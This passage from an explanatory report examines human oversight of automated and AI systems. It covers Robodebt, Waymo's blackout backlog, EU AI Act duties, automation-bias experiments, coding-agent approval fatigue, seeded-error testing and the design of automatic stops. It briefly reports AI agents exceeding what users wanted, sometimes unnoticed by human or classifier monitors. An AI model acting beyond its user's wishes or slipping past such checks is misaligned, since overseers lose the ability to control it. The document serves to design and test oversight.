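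### What the person needs

Assigning someone to a decision does not mean that they can make it well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
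- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that outweighs this.

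On this account, oversight is effective only if all four conditions hold. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the task, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that open. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for certifying that a system is safe.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but the EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess, so advisers were poorly placed to judge whether a result was right. Some local managers, afraid of scrutiny from above, discouraged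 or prohibited overrides, which left advisers in those offices with no real option to override, even though the software allowed it.

The weak point in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, was the goal managers set. The system compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records and generated debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many passed them on without a proper check because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

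The EDPS treats this as a failure of fitting intentions, since staff could in theory have understood and overridden the notices. That reading is fair but narrow, because a volume target also limits the time a reviewer has for each case, and so what they can find out. An employee who cared about accuracy would have had to miss the target to check cases properly. Before relying on human review, a designer should ask what happens to employees who often override the system and to those who never do.

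Sterz and colleagues identify a similar problem with accountability. Overseers can be more careful when they know they may have to explain their decisions. But if they must file a report for every override and none for approvals, some will approve to avoid the report. Asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals would reduce that incentive.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure without having had real control over it. The person shields the system and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Chiodo and colleagues take up her argument and add that this can keep a faulty system in use, because investigators stop looking once they have found someone to blame.

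After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready". The board found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the finding was an example of hindsight bias. He believed the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Sterz and colleagues argue that three of the four conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, together make someone morally responsible. The officer had the power to end the engagement, but if Hawley is right, he did not know one was under way until it was too late to understand it. Much of the responsibility then shifts to whoever designed a "ready" command that could fire a missile.

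People in this position may sense that they have little control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Overseers who feel little connection to the outcome may well pay less attention, although the experiment's findings on responsibility do not establish that. Gaube and colleagues consider the worst outcome of poor design to be people having responsibility without the means to prevent harm, because this creates an illusion of human control.

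### How many people, and what happens at the peak

Even capable and well-motivated overseers can't keep up if there are too few of them. Suppose the retailer's rules send 200 requests an hour to five operators, who need an average of one minute for each and so can clear 300 an hour. In a standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and handling times vary, the average wait is about 12 seconds. At 290 requests an hour, still within the operators' capacity, it rises to five and a half minutes, because they have too little spare capacity to catch up when several requests arrive close together.

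Now suppose that a product recall raises the number of requests to 1,000 an hour. The backlog grows by 700 an hour, and the wait for a new request is:

wait = (arrival rate − clearing rate) × time since the surge began ÷ clearing rate

After 30 minutes, 350 requests are waiting. The operators handle 300 an hour, so a new request will wait 70 minutes. If demand then returns to 200 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 100 an hour and takes another three and a half hours to clear.

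The effect on safety depends on whether the operators approve or veto refunds. If they have to approve each refund, customers wait. If refunds go out after an hour unless someone objects, the veto stops working about 26 minutes into the surge, even with no fault in the software or mistake by the staff. By then the wait for review has passed an hour, so new refunds go out before anyone sees them.

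Keeping up with the surge would take 17 operators. Filling even five seats around the clock takes 21 people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays and illness. Few organisations will pay for enough staff to cover a rare peak, so they need a plan for it. They can reduce the number of requests, answer the most urgent first, or stop accepting new work when the queue reaches a set length.

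Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had such a peak in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in a spike that created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

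The queueing model assumes that requests arrive independently, but a blackout affects every car at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked during smaller outages. A stationary car can also make the queue worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. The order in which staff answer requests matters in that case, because a car may be unable to follow an instruction until the one in front moves. Smith also speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could have lengthened the delays beyond what a shortage of staff would explain.

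Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. A limit on the queue would turn his advice into a rule. For example, the company could stop sending out cars when the wait for an answer exceeds one minute, so nobody would have to judge how bad the blackout is.

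Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and continue training first responders. The software change rightly aims to reduce requests to staff, which helps every car in the queue. But it removes a human check in unusual conditions, when the check was most likely to matter. If staff had confirmed the car's choice nearly every time, the loss is small. Waymo's post does not give that rate, the number of requests or the length of the delays.

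### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that authorities use to grant or reclaim welfare benefits. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training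 and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in welfare or recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

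The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. Authority and a means of stopping the system give overseers causal power, and training improves their epistemic access. An employer's targets are harder to regulate. Neither article limits the number of cases per person or sets a minimum time for each, so a deployer could appoint trained overseers with full authority and still give them more cases than they can read.

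## Finding out whether reviewers catch errors, and helping them do so

Reviewers can have full authority and enough time for each case and still miss most of the errors. The share they catch is called the hit rate, and in experiments it has often been below half. An organisation has to measure its own hit rate because it can't infer that rate from how busy its reviewers are or how confident they feel.

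### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of the rest. One of those tasks is checking that the automation works. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge pointed out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. Operators can't follow the computer's rules in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

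Long stretches without errors make it even harder for reviewers to catch them. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. If someone checks 200 of the refund agent's payments a day, and these contain one error on average, there will be no errors to find on more than a third of days.

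This can go fatally wrong, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second at that point, partly so that the operator could take over. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car.

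The operator was therefore the last safeguard, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer. Watching television at the wheel was also a deliberate breach of the rules, unlike most lapses of vigilance. Uber could have discovered it, because each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked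 at the recordings. Five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second operator in the car.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias affects even attentive experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

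| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. The radiologists did not also read images without AI, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to read, but they would have to be much harder than the rest to explain gaps this wide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports another study, in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at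 those cases, so the AI's suggestion may have influenced where they looked as well as what they concluded.

Advice can also be unfair, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or played a trust game. About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest used a "fair" AI that disregarded gender and nationality.

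Participants followed the two systems equally often, in about 55% of cases. Someone choosing between two applicants at random would agree with a recommendation about half the time, which may be why EU Policy Lab (2024), a team at the Commission, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored" the advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of automation bias in general, but better evidence that reviewers do not filter out discrimination. The generic AI still pushed decisions towards the applicants it favoured. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants overrode it to follow their own preferences. On average, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones.

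Reviewers of an AI agent's work have the further difficulty of deciding what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

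Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of these the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One silent defect ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example might not have. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not recognise what it meant.

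The order of tasks also seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive because only six people contributed to the 11. It does fit the evidence on vigilance, and if it holds, one task with correct code is enough to undo most of the caution that a failure creates.

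### Approval fatigue

The largest comparison of human and automated approval also involves coding agents, although it comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent in question, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and introduced an alternative, a classifier (an AI model) that decides whether to allow or block each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the users' acceptance rate at 97%.

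A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 99.5% of its payments. To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

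The comparison leaves out the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that each side would have refused. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, which is reassuring but comes from a different test. The same post reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, a worse result than in the comparison. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

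The testers also weren't protecting anything of their own, and a developer might take more care with a company's live database than with a test environment. The fall over a session may partly reflect differences between the people who saw many prompts and those who saw few. Anthropic also chose what to compare, and it benefits if customers let its agent work for longer without interruption. Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to account for a gap between 13.6% and 89%. The classifier probably does better than people who click through prompts, but the test doesn't show that it does better than someone who reads a few important requests carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

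People who tire of approving actions may also switch the checks off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Independent evidence, including Yan's finding that people had approved most of an agent's overreach, is consistent with Anthropic's figures but measures less. Before their programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described approving commands without examining them. One said they checked the system's work at first and became "mindless" once they knew it was doing a good job. Such interviews make the mechanism plausible but can't confirm how steeply the hit rate falls, so Anthropic's figures still need to be replicated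 by outside researchers.

### What a 40% hit rate leaves behind

Suppose the retailer pays for the 21 shifts a day needed to check all 10,000 of the refund agent's decisions. The reviewers catch 40% of the 50 wrong payments, about the same share as the programmers caught, and flag 5% of the correct decisions as wrong.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 20 | 30 | 50 |
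| Correct decisions | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

The reviewers miss 30 errors, and only about 4% of their flags are right. With *e* for the error rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *h* × *e* ÷ (*h* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*))

For the retailer, this is 0.4 × 0.005 ÷ (0.4 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995), or 3.9%. Whoever follows up the flags will find about 25 false alarms for every real error, and may soon start to dismiss them. Doubling the hit rate to 80% would raise the share to only 7%, because errors are so rare that false alarms would still far outnumber them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 29%.

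Overall accuracy is useless as a measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. The reviewers decide 94.7% of cases correctly, but a colleague who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time. At a 40% hit rate, the reviewers' saving also falls from about €190 a shift to €76, before counting the 498 customers whose cases they wrongly held up.

The number of flags is also a poor indicator of a rise in errors. If a fault raised the agent's error rate tenfold, to 5%, the number of flags would rise by only 30%, from 518 to 675. A manager would see the change much more clearly by counting only the flags that turn out to be right, which would rise from 20 to 200.

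### Measuring a hit rate with seeded errors

Reviewers' records show which errors they caught but not which they missed. The retailer could have someone recheck approved payments. But if reviewers catch 40% of errors, only about one approved payment in 316 is wrong, so finding 100 missed errors would take over 30,000 rechecks, even if the second check were perfect.

It is much cheaper to plant errors whose answers are already known. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The retailer could do the same:

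1. Collect past errors that came to light in some other way, such as through complaints or audits, and make altered copies of about 100 of them. Errors that reviewers once caught are likely to be too easy.
2. Mix the copies into the normal queue, so that they look like any other case and arrive throughout the shift. Keep them disconnected from the payment service.
3. Tell reviewers that some cases are tests, but not which ones.
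4. Count a catch only if the reviewer flags the case for a relevant reason.
5. Record how often the same reviewers flag correct decisions. A reviewer who flags 40% of cases at random also has a hit rate of about 40%.

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, the true rate is probably not exactly 40%. A standard approximation to the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*h* × (1 − *h*) ÷ *n*)

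Here *n* is the number of seeded errors. With 40 caught out of 100, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 30% and 50%, and reviewers would miss between 25 and 35 of the 50 daily errors. This is precise enough to rule out a hit rate of 80%, but not to tell whether new training has raised the rate from 40% to 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors. Splitting the 100 among four kinds of error leaves 25 of each and a margin of 19 points. Even if reviewers caught all 100, the true hit rate could be as low as about 96%.

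The formula accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the seeded errors resemble real ones, and a poor choice of errors could distort the result more than a small sample would. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. An organisation that seeded only the easiest kind of error would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

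Seeding also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people notice errors more when they meet them more often. Adding one seeded error a day to the 200 sampled refunds would take 100 days to produce 100 seeded errors, and even that would double the usual number of errors reviewers see. Adding ten a day would take only ten days, but reviewers would see about 11 errors a day instead of one and would probably catch a larger share than usual. The slower schedule therefore gives a more realistic figure. If the retailer needs an answer sooner, it should treat the result as an upper estimate of how well its reviewers do when errors are as rare as usual.

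### Which remedies help

Seeded errors may improve reviewers' work as well as measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. In the second round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better aimed and they better understood what the checks showed. Practice may account for some of the gain, and one participant said seeing their results had made them suspect a trap. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The order of the programming tasks suggests that caution may fade after a single success. If so, an annual exercise will have little effect, and reviewers need seeded errors all the time.

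Another remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the system's. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help, can reduce over-reliance. For the refund agent, reviewers would read the claim, enter a decision, and only then see what the agent had decided. Only disagreements would need a second look. This rules out the most direct form of automation bias, because reviewers have no output to defer to when they decide. But they have to do the whole job themselves, which takes longer, and Bainbridge's irony still applies. If the system is better than they are, most disagreements will be their mistakes. Reviewers also bring their own prejudices, like the professionals who favoured applicants of their own nationality. The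 remedy is sensible for a small number of consequential decisions, and for the sample that an organisation uses to measure its system.

Fewer prompts should help if fatigue is the problem, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it is. Users who accept 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People may reject a plan only as a matter of taste, so the two figures don't compare hit rates, but they do suggest that people read plans. However, any filter that reduces the number of prompts will also hide some errors from reviewers. Suppose a rule sent reviewers only the 1,000 most suspicious refunds, and these contained 30 of the 50 errors. At a 40% hit rate, reviewers would catch 12 errors instead of 20. To do as well as before, they would have to catch two-thirds of the errors they saw. But the work would take about two shifts instead of 21, and each shift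 would save about €460 instead of €76. The retailer could also give reviewers several minutes for each case, which should raise the hit rate.

The content of a prompt matters too. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that software should show what a passed check does and does not establish, and point out untested requirements. They have not yet tested this idea, but it addresses the failure they observed, in which people checked the wrong things. For example, a reviewer who sees only "Approve refund of €180?" may approve it without checking, but has a reason to investigate if the prompt adds that the customer has had four refunds this month and that the warehouse has not received the goods.

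Explanations are a less reliable remedy, though designers often add them for this purpose. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw explanations, which showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted for or against an applicant. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, yet these users followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. The explanations clearly weren't enough, but the experiment can't show whether they made matters worse, because Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the systems without them.

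Other kinds of explanation may reduce over-reliance. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sander de Jong and colleagues, who used partial explanations for this purpose. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing how probable each of the system's outputs is and teaching users how it reasons, though his experiment tested neither. A useful explanation makes it easier to discover that the system is wrong, for instance by linking to the warehouse record on which a refund depends. A fluent paragraph about why the refund is justified may make an error harder to notice.

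After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when an operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, alert the operator at once and send a report to a supervisor. This would probably have caught the operator in Tempe, who had looked down for 26.5 seconds at one point earlier on the same trip. Such cameras are less useful for desk work, because someone can look at a screen without thinking about what is on it. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked their participants' eyes and found no reliable difference in gaze between those who fixed a silent defect and those who missed it.

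Uber also went back to two operators in each car, one of whom has the sole job of watching the road. The NTSB thinks a second operator provides another chance to spot a hazard and reminds the first to pay attention, though nobody has measured the effect in these cars. In theory, two reviewers who each independently caught 40% of the refund agent's errors would together miss 18 a day, compared with 30 for one reviewer, but they would cost twice as much and raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

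In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In Anthropic's test, a person and a classifier judged every command, and the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous ones. The testers would have refused about 16 of those if their catches had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only six. Two people who see the same misleading suggestion, as the radiologists did, would probably miss the same errors even more often. A second reviewer should therefore judge the case without seeing the first one's verdict, and preferably from different evidence. For a refund, a warehouse scan showing whether the goods came back may be more useful than another person reading the same claim.

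## Designing an automatic stop

If the refund agent began paying 2,000 refunds a minute, the retailer would have only 30 seconds to act. Neither a second reviewer nor a warehouse scan would help, so the retailer needs an automatic stop, or trip. To design one, it has to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, how many sensors must detect a breach to trigger the stop, what the stop does and who may restart the agent.

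In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing rods above the core. Sensors measure the neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power, and the cooling water's pressure, temperature and flow. If any of these crosses its threshold, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets and the rods drop. The chain reaction stops within seconds, without any action by the operators. The fuel still gives off heat afterwards, so the plant also needs a way to cool it.

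### What to measure and where to set the threshold

The signal that triggers the stop has to appear early and look different from anything in normal operation. A reactor needs several signals because faults show up in different places. A failed coolant pump first reduces the flow of water, whereas a control rod withdrawn by mistake first raises the neutron flux. The signal should also come from outside the system being stopped. A faulty refund agent might record its payments wrongly, so the retailer should count them at the payment service.

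Suppose the trip counts payments per minute. The agent receives about seven requests a minute, and for simplicity each leads to a payment of €80. If requests arrive at random and at an even rate all day, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Trip at | False trips from chance alone | Paid out before the trip, at 2,000 refunds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 a minute | About 8 a day | €1,200 |
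| 20 a minute | One every 17 days | €1,600 |
| 25 a minute | One every 20 years | €2,000 |
| 100 a minute | Practically none | €8,000 |
| 1,000 a minute | Practically none | €80,000 |

A threshold of 25 requests a minute would be ideal only if requests arrived at an even rate. A product recall that multiplied them by five would bring about 35 a minute, and the trip would stop the agent just when customers needed it. A threshold of 100 leaves room for that increase. If the payment service took another five seconds to stop after the trip, the retailer would lose about €21,000 in all, well within the €80,000 it can accept. With a threshold of 1,000, the agent would have spent the whole €80,000 before the stop began.

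The higher threshold misses slower faults. An agent that paid 90 refunds a minute would never trip it and would pay out €80,000 in 11 minutes. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these faults but cause more false trips.

Comparing refunds paid with refunds requested eases the trade-off. A recall raises both, but a runaway agent pays more refunds than customers have requested. A second trip that fired once payments exceeded requests by 50 would catch the slower fault in about 36 seconds, after about €4,300 in refunds. It could still fire by mistake when the agent cleared a backlog after an outage.

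*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a simulated stock market with 400 trading agents built on AI language models. With the halt threshold set at three standard deviations, agents that used DeepSeek's model caused an average of 0.6 halts in a calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut that to 0.2. Agents that used Google's Gemini bought whenever the price dipped, which made the price move more. They caused 2.4 halts an hour at three standard deviations and 1.5 at five. A company that changes the model inside its agent may therefore need to adjust the threshold.

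False trips also cause harm. Each reactor shutdown stops output for hours or days and stresses the plant's equipment. People also lose patience with a trip that keeps firing for no reason, and may bypass it.

### How many sensors must agree

With a single sensor, one faulty reading can stop the plant and one dead sensor can leave it unprotected. Adding a second sensor helps with only one of these problems. False trips roughly double if either sensor can trip the system, and missed trips roughly double if both must agree. With three sensors, the designer can require any two to agree, which is called two-out-of-three voting.

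Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of real faults and gives a false signal in 1% of normal readings, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two-of-three voting, both figures come from 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the chance that one sensor is wrong. Voting also makes maintenance easier, since technicians can test one sensor while the other two stay in service. Many reactors have four sensors for each variable and trip when two agree, which leaves a spare during tests.

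These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. If three programs read the refund agent's payments from the same faulty database, all three would be wrong, which is an example of a common-cause failure.

### What the stop does

A reactor holds its control rods up with electricity, and gravity drops them if a cable breaks or the supply fails. Engineers call this "de-energise-to-trip". This design turns many faults in the safeguard into false trips, which people notice, instead of missed trips, which they may not notice. The retailer could copy it by having the payment service pay only while it receives a regular permission signal from the trip. If the trip's software crashed, the signal would stop and so would the payments.

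Triggering on the loss of a signal is a poor choice where a false trip is dangerous. Some fire-suppression systems flood a room with carbon dioxide, which can kill anyone inside, so designers usually make the release depend on a positive signal. They then need backup power and wiring checks so that the signal can get through.

Software can also fail by freezing. A watchdog timer counts down, and the software has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the software misses the deadline, the timer stops the machine or restarts it. But a simple watchdog detects only missed resets, so it can miss software that is still running but making errors. Knight Capital's router ran continuously while it sent millions of orders by mistake, so a simple watchdog would not have stopped it. Designers can make the test stricter by allowing a reset only after the software has checked its own results.

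A dead man's switch applies the same idea to a person, letting a machine run only while its operator holds a handle or presses a pedal. In January 2003 a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in position. The train derailed and seven people died, including the driver. To prevent this, many trains also have a device that stops the train unless the driver regularly responds to a prompt. A frightened operator of an industrial robot may grip the switch instead of letting go, so hand-held robot controls often have a three-position switch. It lets the robot move only in the middle position and stops it if the operator releases the switch or squeezes hard.

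The stop itself can be abrupt or controlled. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

| Category | What happens | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once | The payment service revokes the agent's access immediately |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | The agent finishes the current payment, then loses access |
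| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The agent pauses but keeps its access |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that keeps its power could start moving again. Category 0 cuts power immediately, while category 1 brings the machine to a stop first. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but it isn't always the quickest way to end the danger. A heavy saw blade may spin for minutes after losing power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. Category 1 relies on the machine's own controls working, so if an agent may be faulty, the payment service should revoke its access after a few seconds, whether or not it has finished stopping.

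### Who may restart

After a trip, the measured value often returns to normal because the system has stopped. If the refund agent then restarted automatically, the fault would recur. With a threshold of 100 payments a minute, the agent would pay 100 refunds in three seconds, wait for the count to clear, and pay another 100. The retailer would lose about €8,000 a minute and reach its limit in ten minutes, even though the trip worked every time.

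The usual solution is a latch, which keeps the system stopped until a person resets it. On machinery, someone has to reset an emergency stop by hand at the device that triggered it, and then start the machine with a separate action. In a nuclear plant, the operators also have to establish why the reactor tripped before they restart it. The retailer could likewise require someone to establish the cause of a stop before restarting its system. If that person were not responsible for the day's refund backlog, they would be under less pressure to dismiss the stop as a false alarm.

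### How often a stop fails when needed

A trip may wait for years before a fault occurs, and it may break during that time without anyone noticing. The relevant measure is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. For one device that staff test regularly, the average is approximately:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × *T* ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of failures that nobody would detect between tests, and *T* is the time between tests. The chance that the device has failed rises steadily from almost zero just after a test to about λ × *T* just before the next, so the average is about half of λ × *T*. If a device has 0.02 undetected failures a year, its average chance of being in a failed state is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.0025 with quarterly tests. If the refund agent went out of control twice a year, a trip tested yearly would fail to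 stop it about once in 50 years, and one tested quarterly about once in 200.

The formula assumes that every test finds every failure. Suppose the quarterly test misses 10% of them, and these failures remain until the retailer replaces the device after ten years. They add 0.002 × 10 ÷ 2, or 0.01, to the average. The total is about 0.012, higher than for a device with thorough yearly tests. A test that only checks whether the trip's software responds could easily miss a broken connection to the payment service. A good test sends in a false surge of payments and confirms that the trip stops them.

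IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safeguards into four safety integrity levels. For a safeguard that has to act no more than once a year, they are:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A probability of exactly 0.01 counts as level 1, so testing quarterly instead of yearly raises the device from level 1 to level 2 on this measure. For safeguards that have to act more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

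Meeting the numerical target is not enough to qualify for a level. The standard also sets requirements for the design and for how engineers develop and check it, partly because the formula describes parts that fail at random over time, and software doesn't wear out. A programming error that blocks the trip is there from the first day, and testing the same few cases every month won't reveal it if it affects a different case.

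### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A stop can work as intended and still make matters worse, because other systems depend on the one that stops. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

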